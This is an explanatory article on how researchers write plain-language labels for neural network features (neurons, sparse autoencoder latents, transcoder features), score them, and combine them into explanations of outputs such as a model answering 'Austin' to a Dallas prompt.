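# Labelling Neural Network Features in Plain Language and Combining the Labels into Explanations of an Output

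## What is a feature label, and what does it mean to explain an output with labels?

A feature label is a short, plain-language description of what one measurable quantity inside a neural network responds to. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Researchers use language models to write large numbers of these labels, then combine them to explain a single output, such as why a language model produced a particular word or why an image classifier put a photograph in one category and not another. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

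The running example is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a capable language model correctly continues with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so a person would first recall that Dallas is in Texas, and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. We can't tell from the output alone whether the network does something similar or only learned in training to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

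### What there is to label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given token position and layer is an activation vector. Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that information about "Dallas" can reach the position of "is", where the model produces the next word. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so the vector at each position is a running sum of the initial vector and the results added so far. This sum is called the residual stream.

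After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns the logits into probabilities. In practice, explaining the output "Austin" means explaining why the logit for "Austin" was higher than the others. Image classifiers also have logits, one per category.

A neuron in a language model is one coordinate of the hidden vector inside an MLP, a single number that the network computes from the MLP's input vector. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them hard to label, although they are the obvious candidates because every network has them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small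 language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A label for either neuron would have to be a list, and a reader couldn't tell from the list which item was present in a given input.

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. But superposition is probably not the only cause. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly, but for the other inputs it can only give three tokens equal probability. Its average loss, the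 penalty that training reduces, is then ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always gives two tokens equal probability, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though this network has no superposition.

### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. It rewrites an activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present:

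$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The decoder adds the entries back together in those strengths:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of the matrix W_dec is one direction, the **b** terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The dictionary entries are called latents. A latent's activation is one coordinate of **f**, a single number for each input, so a latent counts as a feature in the same sense as a neuron. Training pulls the reconstruction towards the original vector and penalises the total activation, which keeps most latents at zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find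 Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) described the same approach at about the same time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training rewards features that a person can read. Someone has to check afterwards whether the latents make sense.

An autoencoder also describes only a state. An account of an output needs to cover what the MLP does to that state, and autoencoder features make this hard to trace, because each one is typically spread over a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by training transcoders. The equations look almost the same:

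$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

A transcoder takes the vector **x** that enters the MLP and is trained to output the vector that leaves it. It can therefore replace the MLP, and researchers can use it to calculate how much one feature contributes to a later one. Its features seem no harder to interpret than an autoencoder's. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features from each, without knowing which model each feature came from, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the autoencoder's.

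Transcoders come in two main forms. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use this form in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

Two papers from 2026 strengthen the case for using neurons as features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many features it takes to reproduce a model's choice between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave a near-perfect match, and a similar number of autoencoder features did about as well. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open-source transcoders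 and found that in late layers roughly half of all feature activity comes from features that closely match a single neuron. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as coherent as a transcoder feature's, and that subjects mix when weaker activations are included. "Polysemantic" therefore describes a neuron's full range of activations much better than its strongest ones.

Transcoder features still have an advantage over neurons on very specific concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features tied to particular two-word phrases, the transcoder feature they picked fired on the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron they picked almost never did. Which kind of feature to label is still an open choice, and most labelling methods work on either.

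### From labels to a composed explanation

A label describes a feature, or a group of features treated as one, across all inputs. A composed explanation combines the labels of several features to explain one output on one input. In the running example, the explanation might be that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and that these, together with features for naming a capital, raise the logit of "Austin".

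Producing such a sentence takes several stages. A program writes a label for each feature, usually by showing a language model some passages on which the feature is most active. It scores the label, for instance by checking whether a reader who has only the label can predict where the feature will be active. It then chooses the features that contributed most to the output from all those active on the prompt. It merges features with similar roles, since several may respond to Texas in slightly different contexts. Finally, it orders the merged groups and presents them as a graph or text. The order of these stages can vary. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use the Dallas prompt quoted above, but they choose the features first and label only those.

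### The Dallas prompt by hand

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic labelled and grouped features themselves for nearly the same prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They gave the model the prompt and computed an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which. They read the passages that activated each feature, labelled it, and collected related features into groups called supernodes.

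A group of features for Texas lay between "Dallas" and "Austin". The Dallas features fed the Texas features, and these, along with features for saying a capital, fed features that promote the word "Austin". There was also a direct path from the Dallas features to "Austin". Both of the explanations that fit the output were therefore partly right in this case.

The graph describes the transcoder-based stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph against the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and noted which California features became active. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on those California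 features in the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues later obtained similar results in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using plain neurons, so the intermediate step is not specific to Anthropic's model or its transcoder.

Reading a graph by hand is slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot its key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, though follow-up tests take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an estimate of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Šekrst and Geld compare this labour with the scale at which people use models, which is billions of times a day. Researchers are therefore interested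 in having a language model read the graphs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Anyone who knows some American geography would have found "Dallas, Texas, Austin" convincing before anyone had examined a single feature, which is a reason for caution. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the real basis for the prediction.

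Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can measure only how plausible an explanation is, because people who could already tell whether it matched the model's workings would not need it. Measuring whether explanations help people at a task has the same limitation. They imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as the reasons for a decision. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the decisions with sensible-looking highlights, but they learn nothing true about how the model decided.

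Jacovi and Goldberg also doubted that any explanation would be perfectly faithful, since explanations are approximations and lose information. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Nobody has settled how to measure this degree of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026 thesis, still treats it as an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. The problem is pressing for labels because language models write them. According to Feldhus and Kopf's survey, free-text explanations from language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

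### Three kinds of claim

A composed explanation is faithful only if each label describes its feature correctly, each feature mattered for this output, and the features affect one another as described. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Ameisen and colleagues initially mistook a feature's meaning when they studied how models add two-digit numbers. They took the feature to stand for "the sum ends in 5", based on the text that followed. They then checked a full table of additions and found that it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The feature did push the answer towards a final 5, but a reader who trusted the first label would wrongly expect it to fire on 7 + 8 as well.

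A feature can also have a good label and be active on the prompt, yet make no difference to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that this is a risk with transcoders. After a small learned correction, a pruned set of neurons matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, but matched the MLP's own output less well. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore has little effect on what the model predicts. Sometimes only part of a label is relevant. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas, but law played no evident part in producing the answer "Austin".

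Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs of how features interact for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activated one another along a path of seven steps, and a Denmark feature then set off a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and its graph no longer showed the mutual reinforcement. The two graphs contain the same concepts but show different mechanisms, so they cannot both describe the model accurately.

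The swap to California supports some of these claims better than others. "Sacramento" would be a surprising answer if the features Lindsey and colleagues exchanged had nothing to do with states, or had no influence on the answer. The swap is much weaker evidence about how much of the original answer, "Austin", came through Texas and how much came directly from Dallas.

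## How does a program write a label for a feature?

A label can only be as good as the evidence behind it. Ameisen and colleagues corrected their label for the addition feature by looking for better evidence. A program that labels millions of features can't do this, so its designers have to decide in advance what evidence it will use. It can use the inputs that activate a feature, the outputs that the feature promotes, the weights that connect it to the rest of the network, or the vector that defines it.

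### Matching a feature to a list of concepts

The first automatic methods labelled neurons in image classifiers and picked each label from a fixed list. Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) used images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each concept, such as water. For each neuron, a program compared the pixels where the neuron was active with the pixels marked for each concept and chose the concept with the best overlap.

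Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, let labels combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, with a list of 1,105 concepts. They counted a neuron *n* as active at a pixel if its value there was among its highest 0.5%. The score of a candidate label *L* is the intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{\text{number of pixels where } n \text{ is active and } L \text{ applies}}{\text{number of pixels where } n \text{ is active, or } L \text{ applies, or both}}$$

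In a made-up example, a neuron is active on 100 pixels. The images contain 150 pixels of water, and the neuron is active on 80 of them. The label "water" scores 80 / (100 + 150 − 80), or about 0.47. Now suppose 60 of the water pixels are blue, and the neuron is active on only 5 of those. The label "water AND NOT blue" covers the other 90 water pixels, including 75 where the neuron is active, so it scores 75 / (100 + 90 − 75), or about 0.65. Mu and Andreas found, for example, the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

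There are far too many formulas to try them all, so the program starts with single concepts, extends the best ones with further concepts, keeps the ten highest-scoring formulas and repeats. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Across all the neurons, the average score rose from 0.059 to 0.099, which is still a poor overlap. Part of the problem is that the list of concepts is incomplete. The three concepts in the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, but the list had no entry for those, so the label looks like nonsense at first.

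Mu and Andreas also labelled neurons in a small language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The neurons with the best-scoring labels were active when the model was less accurate. Many of these neurons responded to crude cues, such as the word "sitting" appearing in only one of the two sentences, and a short formula describes such cues well. A high-scoring label can therefore be a sign that the network relies on a shortcut.

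Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for marked pixels. They used CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into comparable vectors. Given a set of images and a list of words, their program computes a concept-activation matrix

$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

where *I<sub>i</sub>* is CLIP's vector for image *i* and *T<sub>j</sub>* is its vector for word *j*. Each column shows how well one word fits every image. The program then records how active the neuron is on each image, and picks the word whose column best matches that record. Ordinary cosine similarity worked badly for this comparison, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. A measure that concentrates on the most activating images, with a penalty for words that are likely anyway, worked best.

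CLIP-Dissect can label five layers of a standard classifier in four minutes. Neurons in a classifier's last layer make a good test because each one stands for a known category. On 267 of these neurons in a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect picked the exact category name 58% of the time, compared with 44% for Network Dissection using the same list of possible labels. The accuracy of the labels depends on the list. In a second classifier, labels from a list of 20,000 common English words had an average similarity of 0.53 to the true category names, where 1 is a perfect match. When the list contained the category names, the average was 0.97.

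MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues also published in 2022, has no list at all. They trained a captioning model on descriptions that people had written for sets of images. For a neuron whose most activating images are *E*, MILAN looks for the description *d* that maximises

$$\log P(d \mid E) - \log P(d)$$

The second term keeps generic phrases from scoring highest. Suppose "animals" has probability 0.4 given the images and 0.1 in general, while "spotted dogs" has probability 0.05 given the images and 0.001 in general. "Animals" is the more likely caption, but it scores ln 4, or about 1.4, while "spotted dogs" scores ln 50, or about 3.9. Even so, when Oikarinen and Weng compared MILAN with their own method, they found many of MILAN's labels too generic or wrong.

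### Showing a language model the text that activates a feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI brought free-form labels to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, along with the activation values, and asked it to describe briefly what the passages had in common. Most later pipelines follow this design. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi and colleagues generated several labels per neuron and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations.

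*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source program that labels the latents of sparse autoencoders. The program runs the language model over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each latent is active. For each latent, it selects 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the active tokens and lists their activation values. It gives the passages to an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which generates a short description. In one worked example from the prompt, the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", and the description is common idioms in text with a positive tone. Labelling a million latents costs about $200.

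The choice of passages affected the quality of the labels more than several other changes did. Asking the explainer to reason step by step did not significantly improve the labels, showing it more examples helped slightly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not write much better labels than Llama.

Showing the explainer model only the passages where a feature is most active gives it a biased picture of the feature. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest activations are on the word "buffer". From the top passages alone, the explainer wrote a label about things that separate or protect other things. From passages across the whole range of activation, it wrote a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. A second model then used each label to predict which new passages would activate the feature. It was right 93% of the time with the broader label and 74% with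 the narrower one.

The narrow label fits every passage the explainer received but fails on weaker activations, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found that subjects mix. If researchers test the label only on the strongest activations, they will miss this failure, and the feature will seem more specific than it is. This is a particular problem for explaining a single output, since a feature that matters on one prompt may be only moderately active there.

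Sampling from the whole range gives better labels on average, but it can also make a label too vague. Another latent responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. The explainer found this pattern in the top passages, and its label was 89% accurate. When it was given passages from the whole range, it wrote a label about prepositions, articles and words of possession that was barely better than guessing.

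*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sorts a feature's activations into 20 bins by strength and samples each activation with weight 1/*n*<sup>0.9</sup>, where *n* is the number of activations in its bin. Rare strong activations then appear in the sample almost as often as common weak ones.

All of these methods need text that activates the feature. In one of the larger autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied, with 131,000 latents per layer, an average of 15% of latents never activated in the 10 million tokens. The figure fell to 1% with text closer to the autoencoder's training data, so most of the inactive latents could be activated by some text. The 32-token passages are also too short to show a pattern that extends over several paragraphs.

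### Input-based and output-based labels

A label drawn from activating text is input-based, meaning it describes what makes the feature active. An output-based label describes what the model becomes more likely to produce when the feature is active. An example is "Say a capital" in the Dallas graph.

The inputs that activate a feature can differ greatly from its effect on the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when they amplify it. Together, the descriptions of its inputs and its effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation,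 but has no simple pattern in its inputs. To describe what activates such a feature, an explainer would have to reconstruct much of the computation leading up to it, whereas its effect on the output is easier to see.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to collect evidence about outputs. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

Here **v**<sub>f</sub> is the feature's vector, LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies before its final step, and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that converts the last vector into logits. The result **w** has one number for every token in the vocabulary. A language model writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest numbers and the 50 with the lowest. The calculation treats the feature's vector as if it went straight to the output, so it works less well in early layers, where many later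 layers can still change the feature's effect.

TokenChange instead measures the effect by intervening on the model as it runs. The program runs the model on 32 random passages with the feature fixed at a high value, averages how much each token's logit changes, and gives the explainer the tokens with the largest changes. This method also captures effects that pass through later layers.

In tests on four language models, labels from activating text were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, while output-based labels were better at predicting what the model would write when researchers amplified the feature. The gaps reached 15 to 30%. Labels based on all three kinds of evidence generally did better than labels based on only one, although the labels from Choi and colleagues were slightly better at predicting what activates a feature. Joining the separate labels gave the best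 predictions of what the model would write, while asking a language model to summarise them made the results worse on every test.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two labels by hand for 100 features. They used only labels that had passed both an input test and an output test. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together, so a label can pass a test and still leave out part of what a feature does. For another 23%, the output-based label was a more general version of the other, and for the remaining 13% the labels had no clear relation.

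An explanation that combines feature labels needs to cover both what activates each feature and what the feature promotes. For example, a reader needs to know what activates the Texas features to follow the step from Dallas to Texas, and what those features promote to follow the step from Texas to "Austin". If each feature has only an input-based label, the reader has to guess what it promotes, and will probably guess whatever sounds sensible.

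Output evidence can also help with "dead" features, which never activate on a given collection of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and built prompts from the tokens and labels that their two methods produced. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token. The methods depend on the model's vocabulary, and some features, such as one that tracks a token's position in a sentence, have no natural list of words to promote.

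### Reading labels from weights and connections

VocabProj still relies on a language model to turn its lists of tokens into a label. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read the lists directly, and they look at both sides of a feature. An autoencoder latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. They compare the encoder vector with the embedding matrix *W<sub>E</sub>*, which holds the model's initial vector for each token, and the decoder vector with the output matrix:

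$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_E = \mathbf{w}_{\text{enc}}\,W_E^{\top}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\ell}_U = \mathrm{FinalNorm}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{dec}})\,W_U$$

High values in **ℓ**<sub>E</sub> mark tokens that should activate the latent, and high values in **ℓ**<sub>U</sub> mark tokens that it should promote. A latent counts as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and if the scores concentrate on a few tokens. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models met these criteria on the output side. Liu and Deng chose the thresholds using one layer of each model, so the exact share depends partly on that choice, but the pattern across layers was stable when they varied the thresholds.

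Looking at only the input side or only the output side of a feature is risky, because which side is clearer can depend on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers had a coherent list of output tokens, but many had a coherent list of input tokens. The last layers showed the reverse, and more than half of their latents had a clear output list. A program that used only VocabProj would find almost nothing to label in this model's early layers.

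Liu and Deng checked their output lists by setting latents to zero. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing a latent with a clear list changed the logit of the list's top token more than removing a comparable latent did. They also found latents that seem mainly to direct attention. When active at one token, such a latent changes which other tokens the next layer draws information from. Removing one disturbed the attention pattern far more than removing a comparable latent did. A list of tokens can't describe this effect, and neither can most labels based on activating text. Some features may be hard to label because their role has little to do with any topic.

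For transcoders the weights offer something more, because they give fixed connections between features. If one feature comes earlier in the network than another, its direct contribution to the later one is

$$\text{activation of the earlier feature} \times \left(\mathbf{f}_{\text{dec}}^{\text{earlier}} \cdot \mathbf{f}_{\text{enc}}^{\text{later}}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the same for every input. WeightLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, uses it to build labels layer by layer, without having a language model write them. For each feature, the program collects tokens whose embeddings match the encoder vector unusually well and adds the tokens already assigned to strongly connected earlier features. It then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature. Finally, it reduces variants such as "walks" and "walking" to "walk".

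Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained a label in this way for 59% of features in GPT-2, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma's features, text that a language model wrote from these labels generally activated the feature at least as well as text it wrote from labels based on activating text. But the features often also activated on text that the labels didn't describe. The method finds tokens that work in any context, so it misses whatever the feature does only in particular contexts.

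The second method, CircuitLens, traces a feature's activation back through the attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from one position to another, to find the earlier tokens that contributed most. The explainer then receives only those tokens and the active one. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B was active on various nouns with no obvious theme. The tokens that contributed were words like "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which showed that the feature responds to things the text has already mentioned. An explainer given only the nouns would have been unlikely to find this.

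CircuitLens can also trace a feature's effect on the words the model writes next. One feature in layer 21 was active on the word "on" and certain verbs, and it contributed to continuations such as "the basis of" and "based on".

None of the methods that Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested could predict well what happens when researchers steer a single transcoder feature. Every method scored 0.05 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, including those that used output evidence. They suggest that the labels may not be the cause. A transcoder feature makes a small addition to the residual stream, and features in other layers make similar ones, so changing one rarely has a large effect. They propose testing whole circuits of features instead. If they are right, an output-based label for one transcoder feature describes an effect that a reader would notice only when a group of features acts together.

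### Training a model to read the feature itself

A sparse autoencoder latent in the residual stream is a direction in the same space as the model's activations. A program can therefore try to label the latent by putting its vector into a language model in place of a word and asking the model what it means. In *SelfIE* (2024), Chen and colleagues tried this without special training, but the answers depend heavily on the vector's scale.

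Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to do it. They took latents from Llama 3.1 8B with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions. They gave an explainer model the vector at its input and trained it to produce the label. Then they tested it on 1,550 latents that it had not seen. A language model judged how close each new label was to the one on Neuronpedia:

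| How the label was produced | Similarity to the Neuronpedia label (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, with aligned vectors | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, without alignment | 63.9 |
| Label of the most similar training latent | 58.5 |
| *SelfIE*, best of five attempts | 40.1 |

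The trained models do more than copy the label of a similar latent. They also need fairly little training data. Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score with under 1% of the training latents. In a separate test of how well labels predicted activations, its labels scored slightly higher than Neuronpedia's, 45.1 against 43.3, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the Neuronpedia labels.

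Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of "privileged access", the idea that a model can learn to explain itself better than other models can. The table supports a weaker reading at least as well. The quality of the explanations seems to depend on whether the explainer represents things in a similar way to the model it explains. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B matched it, and the 70B model gained ten points when the researchers first learned a mapping between the two models' activations. Li and colleagues also find that more similar representations go with better explanations.

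In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) did much the same with Google's Gemma 3 models. They inserted the vector at the layer that the autoencoder describes, which ranged from early to late in the model, and trained only the layers after it. The best version, a 27-billion-parameter model trained on 48,000 labelled latents, agreed with Neuronpedia on 52% of a general sample of unseen latents. Without training, the figure was under 2%, and training on just 1,500 examples raised it to 36%. Smaller models trained on 12,000 examples did much worse, with best scores on the same kind of sample of about 20% for the 1-billion-parameter model and 33% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

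The trained 27-billion-parameter model also worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer, with 64% agreement. A lab that trains a new autoencoder may therefore not have to collect activating text again, which is the main practical advantage of the approach.

Agreement with Neuronpedia is an imperfect measure of whether a label is right. In one case the website's label was about lasting and eternal states, while the trained model's answer was "forever". The strongest activations were always on the word "forever", which supports the trained model's label. A more general concern is that the method can reproduce the narrowness of the labels it was trained on. Meng and colleagues claim that it goes beyond surface patterns because it reads the vector directly, but those training labels came from strongly activating text.

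He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, add evidence that the original labels lack. They insert the feature's vector **v** at a placeholder word, scaled to match the vector **h** that is already there:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert}\,\mathbf{v}$$

After a first round of training on Neuronpedia labels, the explainer writes several candidate labels for each new feature. A language model writes sample texts to fit each candidate, and the program runs these through the original model and records the feature's highest activation. The candidate with the highest score becomes the preferred answer, and the best of those that scored clearly lower becomes the rejected answer. Further training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. He and colleagues repeat the cycle once.

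The resulting labels did better than Neuronpedia's on most measures when tested on unseen features. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they scored 46 out of 100 on a test of whether a language model could use them to write text that activates the feature. Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21, and labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for the site scored 40. But in another layer of the same model, labels from Claude and GPT-5 were slightly better at separating activating text from neutral text.

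One feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows how the feedback can improve a label. GPT-5 had labelled the feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but text written from that label did not activate it. The explainer built by He and colleagues labelled it as film titles containing the word "Hates", and text written from that label produced an activation of 12.4, about four times the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia.

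But the training rewards a label for the highest activation it leads to. A label can therefore score well by naming only the strongest trigger, or by listing several triggers, since only one has to work. The film titles may be only the strongest triggers of a broader feature, as "buffer" was. He et al. show that their labels are more distinct from one another than Neuronpedia's, which is useful when several features appear in the same explanation. This result doesn't show that the labels cover a feature's weaker activations.

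### Features with several meanings

Mu and Andreas inspected a sample of 128 image neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to unrelated things. A single phrase for such a neuron must be incomplete or very vague. Several recent methods write a label in parts instead.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start with the passages that activate a neuron most and ask a language model for a deliberately broad description that keeps every plausible pattern. A second step splits the description into single conditions that can be checked separately. The program groups conditions with similar meanings, then refines the description of each group by repeatedly testing how well it predicts the neuron's activations and asking for a better version. The gains level off after about five rounds. Refinement raised the scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 in all three models they studied.

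They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These numbers are hard to interpret because they depend on how many patterns the first description lists and how finely the program groups them. Two groups could also be aspects of a single pattern. The passages all come from the top of the neuron's activation range, so the counts miss meanings that appear only at weaker activations.

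Golimblevskaia and colleagues group the passages by mechanism. For each passage, CircuitLens identifies which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation. It measures the similarity of two passages by intersection over union, the number of contributors they share divided by the total number in either. Passages with similar contributors form a group, the explainer labels each group separately, and a final step combines the results. In Gemma 2 2B, this gave an average of about one group per feature in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7 and about three in layers 12 and 21. So transcoder features, which are supposed to have one meaning each, often become active in several ways. Some of these groups may be variants of one mechanism, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge for layer 12.

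Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also build a label from separate components and improve it through a branching series of revisions.

A label that lists a feature's meanings separately is longer, but it suits explaining one output. Usually only one of the meanings is relevant to a given prompt, and a program can drop the others, which it couldn't do with a single blended label. Each group in CircuitLens comes with a list of contributors, so a program can choose the relevant meaning by checking which contributors are active on the prompt.

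## How can one tell whether a label is right?

If a label is right, someone who has never seen the feature should be able to use the label to predict how the feature behaves. Most scoring methods test this by having a language model make the predictions. Some test predictions of where the feature is active, and others test predictions of how the output changes when researchers amplify the feature.

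### Predicting where a feature is active

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring along with their GPT-4 labels. A language model, the simulator, receives a label and some passages and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a<sub>t</sub>* and the predictions *â<sub>t</sub>*:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

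Bars stand for averages over all tokens. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5. It correctly identifies the two active tokens but misses the difference between their activations, so it scores 0.76. The score depends only on the pattern of activations, so predictions exactly half the true values would score a perfect 1.

The first scores were low. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons that Bills and colleagues labelled scored 0.8 or more. They also warn that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label.

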